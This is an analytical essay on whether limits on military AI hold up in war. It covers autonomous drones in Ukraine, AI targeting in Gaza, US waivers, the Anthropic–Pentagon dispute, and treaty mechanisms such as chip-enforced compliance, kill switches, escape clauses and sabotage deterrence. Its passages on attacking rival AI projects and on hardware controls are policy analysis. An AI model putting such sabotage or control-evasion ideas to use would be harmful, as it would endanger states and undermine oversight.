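The enemy can then adapt by hiding vehicles under nets and smoke, which confuse the tracking software, or by jamming the link further from the front. If the pilot loses contact before finding a target, terminal guidance has nothing to track, and the drone is useless unless it can search for a target itself. Better jamming therefore creates pressure to automate the choice of target, not just the final approach. Human control is also labour-intensive, since each drone usually needs its own pilot, and Ukraine is short of soldiers.

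Most of the drones in use have not gone that far. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its factories made nearly two million drones. In July 2025, the company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 more guidance kits by the end of the year, still a small share of Ukrainian production. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate groups of drones, with a person approving the attack.

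In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence gave the clearest report of a drone that selects its own targets, the Russian V2U. This is an enemy's account of captured equipment. It is reasonable evidence of what the drone was built to do, but not of how often it attacks without a person's approval.

Ukraine continued to invest in autonomous military systems in 2026. In January its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said allies would be able to train AI models on Ukrainian combat data. By the autumn a former defence minister had launched an "Army of Robots" initiative, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). These announcements show Ukraine's intentions, but they are poor evidence of how much its soldiers already leave to machines.

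Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming and let a person stay in control, though they have less range and carry smaller payloads. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used them heavily. This suggests that commanders want drones that hit their targets and will keep a person in control if that works as well as autonomy. But Ukraine has already set aside its treaty ban on anti-personnel mines, so it would probably soon abandon a rule on drones if obeying it meant losing ground.

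### Israel's rules for approving targets

Human control can also weaken before anyone launches a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of AI use at that stage.

Before the war in Gaza, the Israeli military already used a system called the Gospel to help propose buildings and other structures as targets, and it has said that the system produces targets quickly. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024, based on military records and more than 100 interviews, that the high command gave mid-ranking officers authority that afternoon to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a militant. Earlier limits had usually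 been far lower, and riskier strikes had needed approval from higher up. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

The role of a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli publications *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army began to rely on the system's lists after a sample check found them about 90 per cent accurate. One described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

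The military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its software is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as identifying someone, but they contradict each other on how carefully officers checked targets. The interviews are detailed and broadly consistent, though outsiders cannot examine the records of each decision.

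If the officers' figures are right, they show how much time human checks can take in wartime. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, 100 officers working eight-hour days would need more than six weeks. If the error rate were 10 per cent across the whole list, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

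Israel's order of 7 October concerned how many civilians an officer could endanger and who could approve the strike. It would have loosened control even over targets that people had found without AI, so AI alone does not explain why Israel relaxed its rules. But a system that proposes targets faster than officers can study them does more harm when the approval rules are weak.

Whether Israel's survival was at stake is also open to question. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called the campaign Israel's second war of independence, but Hamas could not have conquered the country. Israeli leaders had other enemies to fear, though, and in the first hours they did not know how large the attack was. *The New York Times* found that the military tightened some limits from November 2023, and that it halved the number of civilians it would endanger in certain strikes on low-ranking militants. The rules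 were still much looser than before the war.

### The American waiver for urgent military need

Unlike Israel, which changed its rules by order, the United States has an exception written in advance. The Department of Defense issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it adds a special review for certain autonomous weapons.

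According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense may waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version also included the waiver, which, according to Breaking Defense, covers most of the review but not the legal assessment.

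There is little evidence of how the safeguard works under pressure. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the relevant committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. That may discourage casual waivers, but in an emergency the weapon could be in combat before Congress learns of the waiver.

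On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, as CSIS notes. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have been published by 5 December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

Other changes reduce the need for an emergency exception by speeding up the ordinary process. In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reported that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department and uses its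 new name, the Department of War, promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

The United States has also revised its targeting doctrine. The revision, approved in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, whereas people now start them. It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

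The doctrine's reasoning resembles the security dilemma, since each side's expectation that the other will automate gives it a reason to do the same. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new four-star Pentagon command for these weapons should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

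### Wartime need in the Anthropic dispute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had terms for the Pentagon that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing in part that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

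Officials argued from wartime need, and once from something close to national survival. In December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical attack in which hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later told a court that Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time for permission to make an exception. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the discussion.

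If Michael's account is right, he had a strong objection, because a commander with minutes to act cannot wait for a supplier. But a missile has no crew, so shooting one down is an odd example of lethal autonomous warfare, and armed forces have long automated parts of missile defence. A narrow exception could have covered the scenario without removing the limit.

The department's formal case relied more on operations already under way. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found no evidence that Anthropic could do so. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how the department uses it. The court also noted that, days before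 the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Officials also argued that they had no time for a milder measure. A government lawyer said in May that the Pentagon chose the designation because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which seems at odds with a claim of immediate danger, though replacing software throughout a military takes time.

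The courts disagreed about how much weight to give the war. In April, during the conflict with Iran, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, partly because judges would otherwise be managing how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The California court ruled for Anthropic in August and found that the government had shown no urgency. In September the appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a broader statute by two votes to one and accepted that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that motive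 did not matter under that law. Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

Most of the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, and nobody showed that the two limits had put the country in danger. A supplier's limit is also easy to escape. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, so the limits could bind the military only as long as it needed Claude in particular.

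### Which limits could survive a war

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, draw on historical attempts to control weapons, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even imperfectly. States want to limit a weapon when its military value is low compared with how horrible it seems, and military value matters most. A limit is easier to sustain if it is clear, armies can comply in practice, others can verify that they do, and few states need to agree. They argue that in battle, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies far more than international disapproval does.

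The table rates possible limits on military AI against three of these factors. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not Scharre and Lamberth's.

| Limit | Military value of breaking it | Ease of verification | States needed | Chance of surviving a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any nuclear launch | Usually low | Low | Nine | Best |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Moderate, higher under jamming | Low | Dozens | Poor |
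| A person carefully checks each target that AI proposes | High when targets are many | Very low | Dozens | Poor |
| A pilot controls each drone until impact | Very high under jamming | Very low | Dozens, plus armed groups | Worst |

Verification is difficult for every limit in the table, so it does little to explain why some are stronger than others. The limit on automating nuclear launch looks strongest because it is as simple as "no gas", involves few states and requires them to give up little. A government gains almost nothing by letting a machine launch its missiles if they would survive an attack, but it might see more value in automation if it fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed its command, although people in a bunker apparently still had to act.

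A requirement that humans control drones until impact also fails because it is hard to comply with. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse of early limits on submarines partly to the practical difficulty of obeying them in war, and heavy jamming creates a similar problem for a drone that must wait for a signal. Fear of reprisal does little to keep a state compliant, because an enemy that is already automating its drones has less left to threaten.

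## Agreement terms that reduce the incentive to defect

Some limits fail in wartime because the forbidden weapon is too useful, and no drafting can fix that. A rule that a pilot must control each drone until impact is probably one such limit. For other limits, the terms of the agreement can reduce what a state gains from a breach or the danger it accepts by complying, and they can give it a lawful way to deal with an emergency.

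### Chips that prove or enforce compliance

A state gains less from cheating if the other side can respond before the cheater builds up a lead. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove that a chip had taken no part in a forbidden training run without revealing what else the chip had done. It could also block the chip from taking part in one.

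Their model sets the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state has no reason to breach if

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should comply unless a breach would give it at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Two equal rivals starting together would each have about a 50 per cent chance, and fast verification keeps a defector's chance close to that. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, so even a small advantage gained through slow detection could make a breach worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at 2 to 10.

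The model has no outside enemy, but we can add one. Suppose a third country might conquer the state if it complies, but not if it breaches the agreement. With the first set of values, once the chance of conquest passes about 32 per cent, the state does better by breaching even if its rival responds instantly, so better verification can't deter it.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one whose rules are enforced by the chips themselves. With enforced rules, a frightened government could not simply order its data centres to ignore them, because changing the rules would take digital signatures from all or most of the members. But a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Under verification alone, if one side cheats, the other can use its own chips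 freely at once. Aarne and Petrie would prefer enforced rules if a few hours of unrestricted computing could be decisive, which they consider implausible for now. However, an agreement based on verification alone could collapse very suddenly, since both sides would still hold large numbers of unrestricted chips.

Each government would also have to trust the hardware. One solution is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. A government expecting a war would have to consider whether its rival could use that lock to shut down its data centres.

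Chip restrictions are even harder to apply to battlefield systems. A chip can barely detect that it is steering a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs, and Aarne and Petrie do not know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war breaks out.

### Matched safety research

An agreement can also make a breach less tempting by making compliance worth more. Gan considers a pause in which the follower has to do as much AI safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify that it does. The obligation ends if either side breaks the agreement, so it reduces risk only when both sides comply.

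In his simulation, matched research lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in his payoff example raises the value of mutual compliance from 2.5 to 2.6, which gives both countries less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. The shortest response window that can sustain the agreement falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the agreement can be sustained until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Inspecting the research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if the increase were less than 27 per cent.

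A small improvement in safety yields a large gain of nearly seven extra months, but this does little for a state in danger. In the earlier calculation, a 9 per cent chance of conquest during the pause was enough to prevent an agreement if resuming AI development would remove the danger. Matched research raises that threshold only to about 12 per cent. A country at war might also want its safety researchers and their chips for other work.

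### Security guarantees

A security guarantee directly reduces the danger of complying. It works best when the state would lose the protection by breaking the agreement. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing theirs when they worked on nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that faces a chemical attack, or the threat of one, can request help from the others, including protective equipment and medical treatment. An AI agreement could likewise entitle a member under attack to defensive software, ammunition or computing power.

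Security guarantees may fail when a state needs them most, because the guarantor then has to make sacrifices or risk a war. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. Troops and stockpiles already in place are more convincing than a written promise, since the threatened government can see them and the guarantor has fewer decisions left to make.

The United States and China could not get this kind of protection from an outsider, because no third country could defend either against the other. They would need assurances about the AI itself. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a guarantee that neither side will get far ahead from a narrower one that the leading state won't use its advantage to threaten other states, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leading state would prefer the narrower guarantee because it is less restrictive. But that guarantee would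 be very hard to verify, since it would have to cover weapons nobody has yet imagined, and by the time they appeared the weaker state might have lost the power to object. A lagging state therefore has reason to demand the broader guarantee early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

### Shared technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a deal in which a technological leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops competing. Both states want to be first to reach transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Under the deal, the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the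 same. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently.

When the rewards of winning are high, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing.

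The result depends on the value of ordinary advances along the way. A laggard far enough behind gives up without a deal if these advances are worth little, but if they are worth a great deal, both sides race whatever the gap. Lower stakes don't necessarily help. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

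A leader that wants a laggard to stay out of the race does better to share technology than to pay it money. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until it poses no threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal or leave it early. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot observe the laggard's research, because free technology may be worth more to the laggard than a small chance of winning.

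Supporters of sharing technology cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without the weapons objected, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. This is good evidence that sharing helped persuade governments to join. The effect of sharing on their later conduct is less clear, since some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek the bomb. Sharing AI technology could likewise encourage defection, because a lagging state that learned to do more of its own research could catch up faster if it secretly broke the agreement.

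The deal also requires the laggard to let the leader reach transformative AI first. A government that expected the winner to end its independence would not accept this in return for better medical software, but it might in return for a share in the most advanced models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could place such models on the laggard's own secure chips, where the laggard could use them privately but not copy them, and the leader could not take them back. Access over the internet would reassure the laggard much less, because the leader could cut it off in a crisis.

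### Temporary escape at a price

Trade agreements offer another way to handle emergencies. An escape clause lets a government break its obligations for a time if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) model governments that sometimes face unexpected political pressure to protect an industry. They find that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that the penalty is neither too small nor too large.

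Suppose that a limit on AI does 3 units of harm to a state in a moderate crisis and 20 in a crisis that threatens its survival. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 5, the state will comply in the moderate crisis and use the clause in the severe one. If the penalty is 2, it will use the clause in both. The penalty also has to be lower than the one the state expects for an ordinary breach, or the state will break the agreement without using the clause. After the mild reaction to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty, a state might not expect the penalty for a breach to be high.

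Outsiders can't verify a state's claim that it is in mortal danger. If the agreement charges states for escaping its limits, and the charge is high enough to deter a government in no real danger, outsiders don't have to judge the claim. Collecting the charge afterward could be difficult, because a government that may not exist next year will readily promise to pay later. The agreement might therefore require members to deposit money or chips abroad in advance.

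The analogy with trade is weakest where a breach can't be undone. A government can remove a tariff or switch off autonomous targeting after a war, though its enemy may doubt that it has switched the targeting off. But a model trained above a compute cap can still be used after the emergency ends, and officials may keep copies after promising to delete it. Temporary escape clauses therefore suit limits on military use better than limits on development. Members might allow emergency training runs only in a data centre they jointly controlled.

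A conditional escape clause could also reduce some of the harm caused by bans on wartime withdrawal. Russia's neighbours left the Mine Ban Treaty in peacetime partly because they could not have left during a war. They might have had less reason to leave if the treaty had let a state under attack suspend one rule, provided it reported the suspension and later resumed compliance.

Scheduled reviews can give a worried government a reason to wait, because it can hope to change a limit lawfully, but they have to come soon enough. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues schedules its first review conference after three years. Gan's example agreement would have failed by then, even with matched safety research. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter, and their draft lets a technical body adjust some definitions and methods in the meantime.

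### Exit and enforcement in the Scher draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes the right to leave easy to claim but attaches severe consequences to using it. Its supreme-interests clause requires 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year, the departing state must send its large AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still attack any project aimed at superintelligence.

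If a state loses its chips when it withdraws, it can't leave in order to build a stronger model, which removes the main advantage of leaving. But withdrawal also becomes nearly useless to a frightened government, which would lose the chips that serve its hospitals and banks as well as those it needs to build better defences. Such a government would probably stay in the agreement and cheat, or openly refuse to comply. Scher and colleagues mention still stronger barriers, including kill switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips. In a war, an enemy could use those switches to cripple the country's computing.

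The draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the party must open the site within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of itself.

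The draft restricts the use of force less. Given "credible evidence" that a state is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start, any party may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions must be a last resort, and the attacker may not seek territory or regime change. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after another country has bombed its data centres.

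Scher and colleagues state the threat of force openly because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when the rules are clear. Clear rules would probably reduce mistakes. But it is dangerous to let a suspected state veto an inspection when it can't veto an air strike, because a government with honest doubts might find it easier to use force than to send inspectors. It would be safer to let a few other states order an inspection without the suspect's consent.

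### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter each other's bids for AI dominance without any treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and states already have the means and motive to threaten them. A state that expects its rival to wreck a destabilising project has less reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing this situation and how to stabilise it, not calling for attacks.

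A state could start by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and go as far as destroying data centres or chip supplies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it, and that governments could improve both abilities.

Critics doubt that governments can meet those conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a missile launch is unmistakable, but a rival's progress towards superintelligence may not be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the arrangement works only if all important decision-makers already believe in it. They also expect it to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will change what a project needs. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that the strategy has no stable equilibrium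 and invites miscalculation. The first claim is too strong, since stability depends on the payoffs, but the risk of miscalculation is real.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If they are right, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation.

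A simple calculation shows which states such a threat could deter. Assume that a government cares only about survival. It will abandon its project if the chance of successful sabotage is at least

(danger if it complies − danger if the project succeeds) ÷ (danger after sabotage − danger if the project succeeds).

| Situation | Danger if it complies | Danger if the project succeeds | Danger after sabotage | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
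|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure state | 5% | 2% | 35% | 9% |
| Same state, if its rival might attack by mistake | 15% | 2% | 35% | 39% |
| State facing invasion | 40% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| State facing invasion, if sabotage only stops the project | 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |

A small chance of sabotage is enough to deter a secure state from defecting, because it has much to lose and little to gain. A state facing invasion is much harder to deter. If sabotage would only return it to the danger it was already in, it may as well defect. To deter such a state, the saboteur has to leave it worse off than it was before defecting, which makes a wider war more likely.

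Threatening a state's AI projects can create the fear that drives defection. If a country might be attacked even while complying, compliance protects it less, and the threat needed to keep it compliant grows more than fourfold, as the second row shows. The country would also have reason to hide and disperse its chips, which would make its rival more suspicious. The attacks on Iran strengthened calls in Tehran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Iran was not in full compliance.

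The threat need not have this effect if a government can reliably avoid an attack by complying. That requires a clear limit and a way to prove compliance, both of which a treaty can supply, and an attacker that holds back when it sees the proof. Sabotage therefore works better in support of a verified agreement than in place of one, because without an agreement each side has to guess which of its projects the other will tolerate.

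### A party to a compute cap under invasion

Suppose a country has joined the United States, China and most other states in a treaty that caps training runs, and a neighbour outside the treaty invades it. The invader may train any model it likes.

In the first weeks of a war, the cap on training computation would hardly matter, because a new model would arrive too late and the data centre would be an obvious target. Software that guides a drone needs far less computation, so even the low cap in the Scher draft would allow it, and the draft permits research on specific applications.

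The pressure to defect would grow if the war lasted a year or more and the invader began training a stronger model, perhaps to find targets or break into military networks. Under the Scher draft, the invaded country would need 12 months to withdraw and would lose its chips. The draft calls for export controls on AI chips against states outside the treaty, which could slow the invader if imposed early enough. But it permits attacks only on projects aimed at superintelligence, and a much weaker model could be enough to win the war.

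Secure hardware could continue to prove compliance after the inspectors had fled. If the chips needed regular permission to operate, the members could also disable any that the invader captured or that went missing. The members would have to keep the chips' locations secret, since the invader could use that information to choose targets.

Help from the other members would matter more. Besides ammunition, they could supply defensive software and access to their best permitted models. If losing this help would make breaking the agreement as dangerous for a state as complying with it, the members would not need to threaten further punishment.

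If the invader's model became a serious danger anyway, the members could allow a temporary exception to the cap. They might train a defensive model in a data centre outside the war zone, let the invaded country use it through secure chips and shut it down when the fighting ended. In return, that country could accept extra inspections and deposit chips abroad. This would be much safer than a secret training run, although the members would have created a model above the cap and would each have to trust the others not to keep it.

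The arrangement depends on the United States and China both wanting the invaded country to survive. If either were allied with the invader, it could block the exception and would probably refuse to help. The invaded country would then have to rely on its remaining allies, and it would probably keep to the cap only as long as it thought a forbidden model would be ready too late to save it.
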